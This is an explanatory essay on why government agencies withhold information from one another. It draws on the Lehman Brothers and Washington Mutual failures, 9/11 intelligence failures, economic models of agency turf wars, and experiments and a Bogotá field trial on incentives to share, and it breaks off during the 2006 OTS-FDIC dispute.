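# Why Government Agencies Withhold Information from One Another

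## What it means for an agency to withhold information

Government agencies often withhold information from one another that would help the public if shared, even when a law or the head of the agency requires them to share it. Most research on this behaviour concerns intelligence services and followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, but agencies also withhold information in financial supervision and public health, and several public bodies now oversee advanced AI. The explanations mostly concern incentives, meaning what an agency and its staff stand to gain or lose by sharing information.

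Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, is an unusually well documented case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its main regulator, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which might have to lend to it, both had staff inside the bank that summer. Both watched Lehman's liquidity pool, the cash and easily sold assets that were supposed to cover its short-term debts. Lehman put the pool at about $40 billion. In June the SEC learned that $2 billion of it was a deposit at Citibank that Lehman could not in practice withdraw. The New York Fed did not find this out until late August. It knew by July that Lehman had pledged $5 billion to another bank, JPMorgan, and realised by 20 August that Lehman was still counting nearly all of that money in the pool, but it did not tell the SEC. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy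 Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that on 20 August the two agencies between them knew of at least $7 billion that was not liquid, and that neither knew of the full amount.

The leaders of the Federal Reserve and the SEC had wanted their agencies to share information. In July 2008 the two agencies signed a memorandum on exchanging it that their chairmen had personally negotiated. According to Valukas, the failure to share information occurred at staff level.

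Cases like this arise because governments divide their work. As the Federal Reserve's chairman, Bernanke (2010) explained to Congress in *Lessons from the Failure of Lehman Brothers* that the Federal Reserve did not supervise Lehman in the 2008 crisis because Lehman owned no commercial bank. The SEC's chairman maintained that the SEC's legal powers reached only Lehman's broker-dealer subsidiary, and the Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw Lehman's savings bank. Information was even more scattered in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the United States, state and local health departments held case reports and vaccination records, hospitals knew how many beds they had free, and the federal Medicare agency held the bills for older patients' treatment. Learning how ill vaccinated people became required joining files from different bodies.

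### What counts as withholding

An agency withholds information when it could pass on something another agency could use but doesn't. The agency with the information is the holder, and the agency that wants it or would benefit from it is the recipient.

The plainest way for an agency to withhold information is to refuse a request for it. The New York Fed asked the SEC for its analyses of liquidity at Lehman and similar firms, and the SEC declined, saying they were still drafts. An agency can also disclose only part of what it knows. According to Valukas, the New York Fed gave the SEC what it specifically asked for and volunteered nothing. Delay is another form of withholding, and it can be indefinite. On 5 January 2000 an FBI agent posted to the CIA's bin Laden unit drafted a report to tell the FBI that Khaled al Mihdhar, later one of the September 2001 hijackers, held a US visa. The agent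 needed approval from the unit's deputy chief and never got it. CBS News, summarising the findings of the Justice Department OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, reported that everyone involved later claimed to remember nothing about the draft. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) also recounts a refusal in this case, in which an FBI agent posted to the CIA asked permission to share a cable about Mihdhar with colleagues at the bureau and was told that this was not a matter for the FBI. The agent asked again a week later and got no answer.

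An agency can withhold only information it has. Lehman used an accounting device called Repo 105 to move about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which made its debts look smaller than they were. The SEC did not know about the practice, and Valukas found no sign that its staff had asked the basic questions that might have uncovered it. This was a serious failure to collect information, and a greater willingness to share with the New York Fed would not have fixed it.

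An official who obeys a legal ban on sharing is not withholding either. American law makes it a crime to give classified information to a person not entitled to receive it, and until late 2001 Justice Department rules kept most intelligence material away from criminal investigators. This distinction is less clear than it looks, because agencies influence the rules that bind them. In 2008 President George W. Bush ordered common rules for sharing sensitive but unclassified information, to replace nearly 60 separate categories. Four categories, including data on weaknesses at chemical plants, kept their old rules, and the Department of Homeland Security controlled all four. Sales thought the most likely explanation was that the department had lobbied for the exemption, but this is an inference, since nobody has published a record of such lobbying. If Sales is right, the department's staff could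 truthfully say that no rule required them to share, but the exemption itself would have come from the department's wish to withhold.

Other agencies lack the means to share information. Their computers may be unable to exchange files, or staff may have no way to search another agency's records. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, found that each agency kept its own database, built on an old design that let users search only their own agency's records. But the Commission wrote that the necessary technology already existed, and that the legal and policy questions were harder than the technical ones.

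Distinguishing these cases matters because their remedies differ. Better collection, a change in the law or a new computer network will each help with the corresponding problem, but none of them does much about an agency that could share information and prefers not to.

### Why the holder and the principal want different things

Economists and lawyers usually analyse this last problem as one between a principal and an agent. The principal is the authority the agencies answer to, such as a president, a minister or a legislature, and the agent is whoever acts on its behalf. The problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot easily check what the agent does. Sales, a law professor who had worked on information sharing at the Justice and Homeland Security departments, applied the idea to American intelligence. The President and Congress want agencies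 to share because pooled information gives them better assessments and so better decisions. The agency that shares bears the burden, while the recipient may get much of the credit.

The gap between the holder's interest and the government's can be large. Let *b* be the benefit to the government as a whole if the holder passes on a particular record, *c* what the holder loses by doing so (staff time, the risk of a leak, lost standing) and *s* the fraction of the benefit for which the holder gets credit. The principal wants the record shared whenever *b* is greater than *c*. The holder, if it looks only to its own interest, shares when *s* × *b* is greater than *c*. Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 2 and *s* is one tenth. The holder would lose 2 to gain 1, so it keeps the record, and the government forgoes a net gain of 8. Economists call this an externality because the holder benefits from keeping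 the record while others bear the loss.

An order to share does not change these numbers unless agencies are punished for disobeying, and disobedience is hard to detect. A recipient can complain about a refusal only if it knows there was something to ask for. The 2008 memorandum had this weakness because it obliged each side to supply information to the extent that the other requested it. The missing $7 billion came to light afterwards, when investigators interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed roughly 35 million pages, which no principal can do routinely.

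This frame is a simplification. Principals do not always want agencies to share; the Justice Department's own leadership set the rules that separated American intelligence officers from criminal investigators. An agency may also answer to several principals, and Sales points out that Congress may raise or cut an intelligence budget for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as where the agency has its headquarters. At Lehman, the chairmen agreed to share but their staffs did not, which suggests that interests also diverge within agencies, between those who sign the agreements and those who handle the files.

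What goes into *c* and *s* depends on what agencies want, and older theories of organization give different answers. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), a general theory of how government bureaus make decisions, the economist Anthony Downs saw bureaus as competitors for functions and resources. He gave officials a mixture of motives, with a growing budget mattering most to the "climbers" whose careers rise with the bureau. In William Niskanen's 1971 model, an agency supplies a service to the legislature in exchange for a budget and tries to make that budget as large as possible. By 1975 Niskanen had narrowed the aim to the part of the budget left over once the agency has covered the minimum cost of its work. Such an agency has a reason to guard what it knows about its own costs, since that knowledge lets it ask for more than it needs.

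The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that budgets explain so much. He argued that agencies care above all about autonomy, which means having few rivals, few constraints from above and a mission that both staff and outsiders understand. An agency's turf is the set of areas it regards as its own to decide, without interference by other agencies. The two theories differ on whether an agency will accept any new task that comes with money, and some evidence favours Wilson. For years the FBI resisted calls from Congress to take on narcotics cases, because its leaders expected the drug problem to prove intractable and to damage the bureau's reputation. An agency that wanted only a larger budget would have accepted. Sales therefore leaves budgets off the list of what intelligence agencies ultimately pursue, and instead includes influence over policymakers and autonomy.

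### Need-to-know and need-to-share

The 9/11 Commission reached a similar view on practical grounds. In section 13.3 of its report, it calls human and systemic resistance to sharing the biggest impediment to analysis that draws on every source, and describes the incentives behind that resistance. Officials risked criminal, civil or internal disciplinary sanctions for sharing something wrongly, and could expect little reward for sharing something useful. They faced no punishment for not sharing, and nobody had to bear the long-term costs of classifying too much material. Under those conditions, a careful official with any doubt about sharing a document will reasonably withhold it.

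The Commission traced these habits to the need-to-know rule, under which a person gets information only if their task is shown to require it, even if they have a security clearance. It said the rule assumes that somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and that the danger of a leak outweighs the benefit of wider circulation. It thought both were outdated Cold War assumptions. The first had proved wrong in January 2000, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, held material that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, another of the future hijackers. Other agencies could have had the material by asking, but none did, and it is hard to see how their analysts would have known to ask.

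Need-to-share reverses the presumption, so that information should reach others unless there is good reason to hold it back. The Commission wanted agencies to stop behaving as owners of what they had gathered at public expense. In the system it described, whoever wrote an intelligence report would separate the facts from any account of how the agency obtained them, and would put the facts first, in the most widely shareable form that still made sense. Analysts at other agencies could search for the report and request more detail, which they would receive if the network's rules allowed it. The network would record each query so that investigators could later see who had looked at what.

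This design addresses much of the security objection, and later laws and programmes borrowed from it. It does less to change the incentives. The Commission recommended that procedures reward sharing, but it did not specify any reward, or any penalty for an agency that carried on as before. Its account of the risks and rewards is a judgement based on interviews across the government, and it gives no figures for how often officials suffered for sharing too much.

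There are also good reasons for need-to-know rules. Foreign intelligence services recruit officials, and every additional reader of a secret is one more person they might recruit. The 9/11 Commission accepted that this danger remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. A report can reveal the spy or the intercepted telephone line it came from, and the agency then loses the source. An exposed spy may be killed. Plans are even more sensitive, because a suspect who learns of a planned arrest can flee. Privacy is a different kind of reason, which applies even if nothing leaks. People hand over medical details or tax returns for a particular purpose, and using the information for another purpose, known as secondary use, can harm them or make them less candid next time.

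It is hard to tell whether an agency has a good reason or a selfish one for withholding information, because it gives the same answer either way and usually only it has seen the material. Sales recounts a dispute from before September 2001, when FBI agents and federal prosecutors in New York were investigating al Qaeda's bombings of two American embassies and the warship USS Cole. They wanted the NSA's recordings of Osama bin Laden's satellite telephone calls. The NSA supplied them at first and then stopped, apparently to protect its sources and methods. The investigators then made plans to collect the calls themselves, with one antenna in Palau, in the Pacific, and another on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean. In response, the NSA handed over the recordings. The security argument may have been a pretext, since the recordings were no less sensitive than before. But the NSA may also have had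 a good reason to change its mind, because a second, improvised interception effort might have endangered the source more than sharing the recordings did.

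## Competition between agencies for influence and territory

The dispute over bin Laden's telephone calls ended when the FBI threatened to compete with the NSA. As long as only the NSA could intercept the calls, only the NSA could write reports based on them, and the FBI's two planned antennas would have ended that monopoly. Sales suggests that the NSA may have refused to share the recordings to protect it. This is conjecture, but it fits his general theory that an agency can lose influence and autonomy, the two things it wants most, by sharing information.

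### Influence over the president

Sales compares an intelligence agency to a firm that sells reports. Its customers are the president and a small number of senior officials, who reward it partly with later budgets and partly, perhaps mostly, with prestige and attention. Their attention is limited, so if the president listens more to the CIA, less time remains for the FBI. This makes the contest for influence roughly zero-sum, meaning that one agency's gain is another's loss.

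An agency that cares about its standing relative to a rival may refuse an exchange that would benefit both. Suppose the CIA and the FBI each hold a file on the same terrorist group and are considering a swap. Let *B* be what the FBI's file would add to the CIA's reports, and *C* what the CIA's file would add to the FBI's reports. A private firm in the CIA's position would swap whenever *B* was greater than zero, even if its trading partner gained more. An agency concerned with its relative standing would swap only if *B* was greater than *C*. If *B* were 6 and *C* were 9, the firm would accept, but the CIA would refuse because it would fall behind the FBI by 3. The government would lose a total improvement of 15.

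Taken literally, this rule implies that two agencies that cared only about relative standing, and knew both values, could never both gain from an exchange. With these numbers, the FBI would come out ahead and agree to a swap, but the other agency would refuse. If *B* were the larger number, the FBI would refuse. Yet agencies do exchange information, so either they also care about other things or influence is not entirely zero-sum. Sales himself writes that it is zero-sum "or nearly so".

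Moderate rivalry can leave a swap of records intact. Suppose a swap gains the CIA 6 and the FBI 9, and each agency subtracts from its own gain a fraction *r* of its rival's. The CIA agrees if 6 is greater than 9 × *r*, which holds as long as *r* is below two thirds, and the FBI agrees at any value of *r* up to 1. If the CIA gained only 1 and the FBI still gained 9, the CIA would refuse once *r* passed one ninth. On this reasoning, rivalry does most damage where one agency holds a record that matters a great deal to another and can expect little in return.

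The example also assumes that the CIA knows the values, but in practice it would not. It knows what its own file adds to its own reports, which Sales calls *A*. It cannot estimate *B* because it has not seen the FBI's file. It cannot estimate *C* because it does not know what else the FBI has, and a name that means little at the CIA might complete an FBI case. The FBI has the same difficulty in reverse. Sales thinks that agencies worry that *C* may turn out larger than *B*, however large *B* is, and so refuse to share. Uncertainty alone would not make them refuse, since the exchange could just as easily turn out better than expected. Officials must also be cautious, which Sales attributes to the damage that mistakes do to their careers.

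The earlier comparison of costs and benefits treated the holder's cost of sharing, *c*, as fixed. Between rivals, the holder may lose standing when the recipient does well, in which case *c* rises with the usefulness of the record. An agency might then share routine material freely and withhold the records that would help most, so a simple count of shared documents would be misleading. Sales expects the problem to be worst between agencies that do similar work, such as the FBI and the NSA, which both intercept communications. Somebody with access to the files could test this by comparing how often agencies refuse close and distant rivals, but Sales offers no such comparison.

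Sales describes his evidence as anecdotal. Most of it concerns the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence digest that the president receives every morning. Space in the brief is limited, and analysts treat getting a report into it as a crowning achievement. Agencies try to place as many items as they can, partly to crowd out their rivals. Analysts are also tempted to overstate tentative conclusions, because striking headlines do best. This is good evidence that agencies compete for the president's attention, but it is weaker evidence about withholding, because it includes no case of an official keeping back a record to win a place in the brief.

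The contrast with private firms holds for separate companies with many customers, but divisions of one company that compete for the same chief executive's favour can behave much like agencies. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016), a game-theory paper on rivalry inside organisations, gives the example of PepsiCo when it owned Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC. The chains competed with one another, and each reported directly to the chief executive. Their managers rarely communicated because they feared giving away trade secrets, and the company missed an estimated $100 million a year in savings from buying supplies and handling data together.

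### Control over the case

An agency that shares information can also lose control of an operation, because other agencies with an interest in it may then ask for a say or try to take over. Sales imagines an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who is spying for Russia. The CIA would want to leave the spy in place and use them to feed false information to Moscow. The FBI would want to arrest and prosecute the spy, and after a public trial the Russians would stop believing anything the spy had told them. Whichever agency discovers the spy first therefore has a reason not to tell the other. Even if both knew they would get equal credit, they would still disagree about what to do with the spy.

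On the night of 21 October 1942, officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's predecessor, broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape that would help the Allies read Axis messages. The FBI had learned of the plan, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents to arrest the burglars. The agents arrived in a squad car with its lights and siren on, which ended the operation. After such an episode, an agency might well decide to tell the FBI as little as possible, but it could also reasonably conclude that the OSS and the FBI should have settled in advance who was in charge.

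Sales applies this idea to the CIA's silence about Mihdhar and Hazmi. He suggests that the CIA may have feared that the FBI would demand to lead the investigation. A prosecution might have angered the Saudi intelligence officials who had supplied information about the two men, and the FBI's involvement might have complicated any attempt to recruit them as double agents. The officials involved said they remembered nothing about the unsent report, so there is little evidence about their motives.

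Officials outside intelligence also fight over territory, as two American bank regulators did over Washington Mutual in 2008, and so do offices within a single agency. In the 1970s the regional offices of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) competed for "buy money", the cash that agents use to purchase drugs during an investigation. The DEA distributed it on the basis of past arrests, and more significant arrests earned more. James Q. Wilson described the consequences in a 1978 book on the FBI and narcotics agents, which Herrera and colleagues quote at length. One organisation might bring heroin from Mexico to Detroit, dilute it there, and send it to Boston or New York for sale. Six DEA regions had an interest in such a case. By pooling their leads they could have built a case against the whole network, but a region that shared a good informant might lose the arrest, and with it some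 of next year's money. Regional directors who believed that the agency judged them by their statistics therefore had a reason to keep leads to themselves.

The scheme pushed agents towards street-level dealers, although most of them preferred bigger cases. The DEA responded by setting up task forces for particular investigations, with members from several regions. The problem continued in another form, because regional offices did not want to lend their best agents and it was hard to decide who deserved credit for a success. All of these offices already answered to one head, so putting rival agencies under a single head may achieve little if that person still makes them compete for the same money.

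### A model of keeping or sharing a project

Herrera and colleagues modeled this kind of choice mathematically. One agency, the originator, controls a project to which a second agency, the partner, could contribute. The originator can keep the project, refer it (hand it over completely) or share it. Each agency with a role in the project then decides whether to work on it. An agency that works incurs a cost *k* and adds its productivity, a number between 0 and 1, to the project's output, while an agency that does not work adds nothing.

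Both agencies care about the output itself, whoever produces it, and the weight *m* measures how much. They also care about a prize, which could be a promotion, a bonus or public recognition. The prize is worth β times the total output, and only one agency can win it. An agency that works alone wins automatically. If the two share, the originator's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between its output and the partner's. Writing *p* for the originator's productivity and *q* for the partner's, and assuming that both agencies work whenever they have a role, the originator's payoffs are:

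- Keep: (*m* + β) × *p* − *k*
- Share: *m* × (*p* + *q*) + β × (*p* + *q*) × (1 + *p* − *q*)/2 − *k*
- Refer: *m* × *q*

Sharing makes the project bigger, which raises both the value of the output and the size of the prize. But it also means that an agency that was certain to win the prize might now lose it. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the reward comes from the prize. To isolate the effect of that share, the model holds the total reward constant by setting 2*m* + β = 1, so a larger prize always means a smaller reward for the output itself.

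In one example, the originator has productivity 0.75, the partner has productivity 0.95, and the effort cost is 0.58. If they share and both work, output is 1.70 and the originator has a 40% chance of the prize. With β = 0.95, *m* is 0.025. Keeping the project nets the originator 0.975 × 0.75 − 0.58, or about 0.151. Sharing nets 0.0425 from the output plus 0.646 from the expected prize, minus 0.58, or about 0.109, so the originator keeps the project. With β = 0.80 and *m* = 0.10, keeping nets 0.095 and sharing nets 0.134, so the originator shares.

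| | β = 0.80, *m* = 0.10 | β = 0.95, *m* = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Originator's payoff if it keeps | 0.095 | 0.151 |
| Originator's payoff if it shares | 0.134 | 0.109 |
| Originator's payoff if it refers | 0.095 | 0.024 |
| Both agencies' payoffs together if the originator keeps | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Both agencies' payoffs together if the originator shares | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The originator switches from sharing the project to keeping it when β reaches about 0.87. Above that point, keeping the project makes the originator slightly better off but leaves the two agencies much worse off in total. At β = 0.95, the originator gains about 0.04, while the two agencies together lose 0.37. In this model, "turf war" refers only to this outcome, in which an originator keeps a project that would have been more efficient to share.

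The model also predicts that an originator of middling productivity will shut the partner out, because it is good enough to manage alone but likely to lose a direct comparison. A strong originator, with productivity 0.95, has an even chance against an equally strong partner, and the larger project is worth the risk. At β = 0.95, its payoff is 0.37 from sharing and about 0.35 from withholding. A weak originator, with productivity 0.55, would not find it worthwhile to do the work alone, so it loses little by letting the partner in. Making a weak agency more capable could therefore reduce total output if it becomes just capable enough to want to work alone.

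Some competition is useful in this model. With β = 0.15, even an agency with productivity 0.95 would lose slightly by working alone (0.575 × 0.95 is less than 0.58), so no agency does anything. The paper concludes that a principal should increase the prize only until turf wars become possible. This advice is hard to follow because the principal would need to know where that point is.

Some of these results depend on the assumptions. In the basic model, each agency fully knows the other's productivity, which is nearly the opposite of the uncertainty that Sales emphasises. A very large prize still discourages sharing in a version where agencies do not know each other's productivity. The prediction about who shares is less robust. In a version where agencies working together produce less than the sum of their abilities, weaker originators share and stronger ones do not.

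### Testing the model in a laboratory

Herrera and colleagues tested the model at Columbia University in the autumn of 2013 with 192 paid participants, each of whom played 60 rounds. In every round the computer paired participants anonymously, chose one of each pair at random as the originator, and set the originator's productivity at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The partner's productivity was always 0.95. The weight on the prize, β, changed every 15 rounds, so that everyone played at 0.15, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, in an order that varied between sessions. The researchers' one change to the model was to divide the prize in proportion to each player's chance of winning it, so that a dislike of gambling would matter less.

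The middling originators behaved much as the model predicted. They kept the project at most 8% of the time at the three lower values of β, and 84% of the time at β = 0.95. Originators with low or high productivity kept it at most 9% of the time at every value, so the large prize alone did not stop people from sharing. Pairs with a middling originator and the largest prize earned 31% of the highest possible joint payoff, compared with 89% in the conditions where the model predicted collaboration. They did worse than pairs with a less productive originator and a β of at least 0.50. Contrary to the model, participants sometimes worked when it did not pay, and at β = 0.50 they often handed over projects when the model predicted sharing, but these choices cost them little.

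The results show that people respond to these incentives when they face them, but not that agencies do face them. The experimenters chose the values of *m* and β, whereas a real agency's weights are very hard to measure. The theory's relevance depends on those weights, because at β = 0.80 the middling originators shared and there was no turf war. Participants also knew exactly what sharing would produce and how the prize would be divided, while an FBI supervisor deciding whether to pass on a lead knows neither.

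The random pairing removed long-term relationships, which could matter a great deal in government. Agencies deal with one another for decades, so they can return favours, build trust or take revenge, and it isn't obvious whether this makes sharing more or less common. Participants also decide alone and keep the payment, while an agency's decision involves many officials whose personal interests may differ from the agency's. The experiment was run partly because turf wars are so difficult to observe directly, which is a good reason, but it also means that there is little field data to check the result against.

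Participants in that experiment shared a project, so it applies to information sharing only by analogy. *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy* (Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu, 2013) describes an experiment in which players exchanged information itself. Each of two players received part of a small database showing which combinations of nationality and language identified a "target", and could earn a bonus by working out the whole database without error. Passing entries to the other player cost money, and players could pass on false ones. Under the cooperative rule, both players received the bonus if either succeeded. Under the tournament rule, only the first to succeed received it. The researchers' theory predicts efficient sharing under the cooperative rule and none under the tournament rule, at least if the players meet only once.

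Berg and colleagues found that competition harmed performance over repeated rounds, in line with earlier research on other kinds of tasks. They also found that players shared more when everyone started with less information. Governments that respond to an intelligence failure by collecting more may therefore discourage sharing, since agencies with more information of their own may see less reason to exchange it. The same doubts about realism apply, because the researchers deliberately left out any story about an organisation and the players never met face to face.

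### The effect of next year's budget

Tai's *Interagency Information Sharing with Resource Competition* presents a purely theoretical model with a principal who watches the agencies and adjusts their resources over time, which neither experiment includes. The principal divides support between two agencies according to how capable she thinks they are. After seeing what each produces, she updates her opinion and can change the division in the next period. She also benefits when the agencies share information. Each agency would like the other's information, but each also wants more of the support.

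In Tai's model, the agencies cooperate fairly easily in the last period but less easily in all earlier ones. If an agency shares a record in an early period, its rival's work may improve, and the principal may conclude that the rival is more capable and give it more support. In the last period, there is no later budget to lose. Suppose an exchange would improve an agency's current work by 3 but lead it to expect a loss of 5 in next year's support. The agency would refuse the exchange this year, but would accept it if there were no next year.

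This reverses the usual result, in which two parties cooperate more easily when they expect to meet again, because either can punish the other later for cheating. Here, expecting to meet again makes cooperation harder, because the principal is also learning from what the agencies produce. Most agencies always have another budget ahead of them, but the logic suggests that they should share more readily when their funding is already fixed for several years or when a programme is about to close. It also suggests that a principal who follows performance closely could make the problem worse. In this one respect, Congress's habit of setting intelligence budgets for reasons unrelated to performance may help.

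### Dividing the credit

If agencies withhold information because others would get the credit, the natural remedy is to share the credit with them. Sales considers several ways to do this but is not very satisfied with any of them. A report could acknowledge in a footnote the agency that supplied the crucial fact. Intelligence reports already contain such footnotes, and agencies still withhold, which Sales takes as a sign that a footnote is too little, though it could also mean that they withhold for other reasons. Naming the supplier as a co-author would give it more credit, but if ten agencies contributed, a tenth of the credit might not be enough to persuade any of them. Sales also considers letting agencies sell information to one another. Setting a price would be simpler than negotiating a share of the prestige, but the buyer cannot value a file it has not read, which is the same difficulty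 as with *B* and *C*.

Sales also suggests using agencies' competition for influence to encourage sharing. The president could refuse to include a report in the daily brief unless the agency that wrote it had already made it available to other agencies. An agency could then no longer gain the president's attention by keeping a report to itself. A central store of reports would be a valuable target for hackers, but Sales thinks a searchable index of short summaries would carry less risk.

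A further step would be to reward agencies only for what they achieve together, but each might then leave the hard work of collecting information to the others. Sales compares this to a village that abolishes private fields: whoever sows the crop does all the work but shares the harvest with everyone, so people sow less. *Multi Agent Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2017) examines the tension between collecting and sharing in a model with one manager and two subordinates. In the model, when the subordinates' information overlaps enough and is not too hard to collect, each one's reward should depend mainly on how well the other performs. Applied to intelligence, this would mean judging the NSA largely by the quality of the FBI's reports.

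Herrera and colleagues also speculate about awarding no prize unless performance reaches a minimum standard. For example, an organisation might threaten to fill a senior post from outside if no internal candidate had done well enough. That makes working alone less attractive, since an agency that keeps a project to itself and produces little wins nothing. However, some agencies may decide that trying is not worth the effort.

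These proposals have had little testing in government. The closest field evidence comes from murder investigations in Bogotá. *CSI in the tropics* (Collazos, Fergusson and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial run with Colombia's national prosecution office. Under the usual procedure, detectives and crime scene specialists each did their own tasks, and one prosecutor directed the early work, then passed the case to another, who might pass it on again. An earlier study had concluded that evidence got lost in these handovers and that nobody had much reason to see a case through. The new procedure created squads of one prosecutor, two detectives and three or four crime scene specialists. Each squad kept a case from the crime scene until the hearing where the prosecution formally brings charges, and a different prosecutor then took it to trial.

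Six investigative units covered the city in rotating shifts. A raffle assigned four of them to the squad system and left two with the old procedure, so the unit on duty when a report came in determined which procedure the case followed. The trial took in new cases until December 2016 and included 1,683 deaths, of which 1,110 went to squads. Many of the deaths turned out not to be homicides. Among the 230 cases the researchers used to compare convictions, 61.6% of the squads' cases had ended in a conviction by May 2019, compared with 49.3% of the others.

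That is a rise of about 12 percentage points, or a quarter. Collazos and colleagues describe it as a 30% increase, but their estimate is 30% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much outcomes vary, not 30% of the conviction rate. The result is statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for differences between cases, and only barely so once they account for having tested many outcomes. With so few units, one very able prosecutor could also have affected the result. The researchers therefore compared the squads' prosecutors with two whom the office hired later to work in the same way. The new prosecutors did at least as well, which makes it less likely that the result came simply from having the best people in the trial.

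The trial is weaker evidence for dividing credit than it first appears, because the squads received no bonus or ranking based on their results. Instead, the same few people were responsible for a case from the beginning, knew who was in charge and could talk to one another. The trial cannot show which of these changes mattered most. Squad staff reported much better coordination, but far fewer staff from the comparison group answered the final survey. The trial also took place inside a single agency. The national police have their own homicide investigators in Bogotá, who took no part in the new procedure.

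The squads may still help with the fear of losing control, which credit does not solve. Each case had one prosecutor in charge from the start, so nobody had anything to gain by hiding a lead to stay in charge. The prosecution office could arrange this because all the squad members worked for it. In the case of the imagined Russian spy, only the president or someone with the president's authority could tell the FBI and the CIA which should lead.

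Closer cooperation within the squads may have left less information in their case files for outsiders, such as auditors or investigators from another agency who open a file years later. The squads' descriptions of crime scene work were nearly half a standard deviation shorter than those of other investigators, and they relied more on standard phrases copied from case to case. Collazos and colleagues think that investigators who can talk directly have less need to write things down.

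## Letting the holder decide who needs the information

The rules often let the agency that holds information judge whether another agency needs it, which gives a holder that prefers not to share grounds for refusing. The holder can ask for proof of the need, but that proof is often in the file that the agency asking for it has not seen. That agency may therefore be unable to prove its need even when it has good reasons for asking.

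### Originator control

American intelligence agencies apply a general version of this rule, called originator control. A report marked this way can go to a new reader only if the agency that produced it consents. Suppose an FBI analyst receives such a report from the CIA and thinks a colleague at the Department of Homeland Security might recognise a name in it. The analyst has to ask the CIA for permission to share the report and explain why the colleague needs it. The most convincing reason would be that the colleague recognises the name, but the analyst cannot find that out without revealing the name.

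Under originator control, the CIA decides whether the colleague sees the report. It is usually the best judge of the harm a leak could do, because it knows where the report came from. But it is a poor judge of how much the report would help the colleague, for the same reason that the agencies in Sales's swap of files could not tell what the exchange was worth.

Like need-to-know, the rule protects sources. A CIA officer can hardly promise to protect an informant if every agency that receives a report may copy it to others. It is hard to know how much useful sharing the rule prevents, since most refusals are secret and analysts who expect a refusal may not ask. The same problem is better documented in bank supervision, where two agencies argued for years about a written test of need. A Senate investigation later published much of what they wrote.

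### The test in the 2002 agreement

Washington Mutual (WaMu) was a savings bank in Seattle with assets of about $307 billion. When it closed on 25 September 2008, it was the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, supervised it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits, so the FDIC's insurance fund would bear the loss if WaMu's assets could not cover those deposits.

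By law, the FDIC can examine any bank it insures, including banks that other agencies supervise, if its board decides it needs to know the bank's condition for insurance purposes. In January 2002 it agreed with the other bank regulators to limit its use of this power. The FDIC (2010) told the Senate in *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* that it had made concessions to reach a consensus, and that the concessions had seemed reasonable when bank profits were at their height.

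Under the agreement, the FDIC could examine a bank that posed "heightened risk", meaning it had a poor official rating or too little capital. Ratings run from 1, for a bank that is sound in every respect, to 5, and 3 or worse counted as poor. If a bank did not meet this test, the FDIC could still ask to join an examination by pointing to material deterioration, or to other developments that might soon put the bank in trouble. The bank's main supervisor, OTS in WaMu's case, both assigned the rating and decided whether the FDIC had met the test. The FDIC could appeal as far as the heads of the two agencies.

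*Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, 2010) called the logic of FDIC access circular. The FDIC had to show that a bank was risky before it could get access, but it needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

The test also ignored how much the FDIC stood to lose. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a bank's loan files would reveal a hidden problem, and that catching it early would save the insurance fund $1 billion. Reading the files is worth $20 million on average, far more than the examiners' time would cost. But a 2% chance does not prove material deterioration, so the FDIC would fail the test. The inspectors general concluded that the FDIC should not have to prove any particular level of risk at a bank as large as WaMu, because its size alone made it a danger to the fund.

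### The requests from 2005 to 2008

Until the end of 2004, the FDIC supervised a smaller bank owned by WaMu's parent company. Examiners remembered a very good working relationship, and OTS routinely used FDIC staff in its own examinations. On 1 January 2005 the parent company merged the smaller bank into WaMu, which left the FDIC as the insurer only. That month, WaMu's board approved a move into riskier lending, including more subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit records.

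OTS granted the FDIC's 2005 request to take part in an examination, but would not let it review Long Beach Mortgage, the WaMu group's subprime lender. OTS argued that Long Beach belonged to WaMu's parent company, not the bank. This argument was weak because the FDIC's legal power also covered a bank's affiliates. The bank took over Long Beach on 1 March 2006, shortly before the examination began, but the FDIC still did not get to see Long Beach's loan files.

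By then OTS had a general policy, which Michael Finn, a senior OTS official, passed on to colleagues in a January 2006 email: "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reproduces the email. WaMu was rated 2. In August the FDIC asked to join the next round of examinations, and on 1 September OTS refused. OTS wrote that the FDIC had not shown a need to participate, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with any of OTS's findings.

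In internal emails, OTS officials gave a stricter reason. They took the test of material deterioration to require a rating of 3. Rymer (2010), then the FDIC's inspector general, told the Senate in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* that the agreement contained no such requirement. On OTS's reading, the FDIC could check OTS's judgement of WaMu only after OTS itself had decided that something was wrong.

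The FDIC replied in October that it did not disagree with OTS's findings and did not have to disagree to get access. It wanted to assess the risk that WaMu, a very large bank, posed to its insurance fund. The dispute went to the two agencies' headquarters in Washington, and on 10 November, about two months after refusing, OTS partly relented. The FDIC's full-time examiner for WaMu could work at the bank while OTS's team was there, but had to send every request for information through OTS's lead examiner. OTS would consider requests to send more staff case by case.

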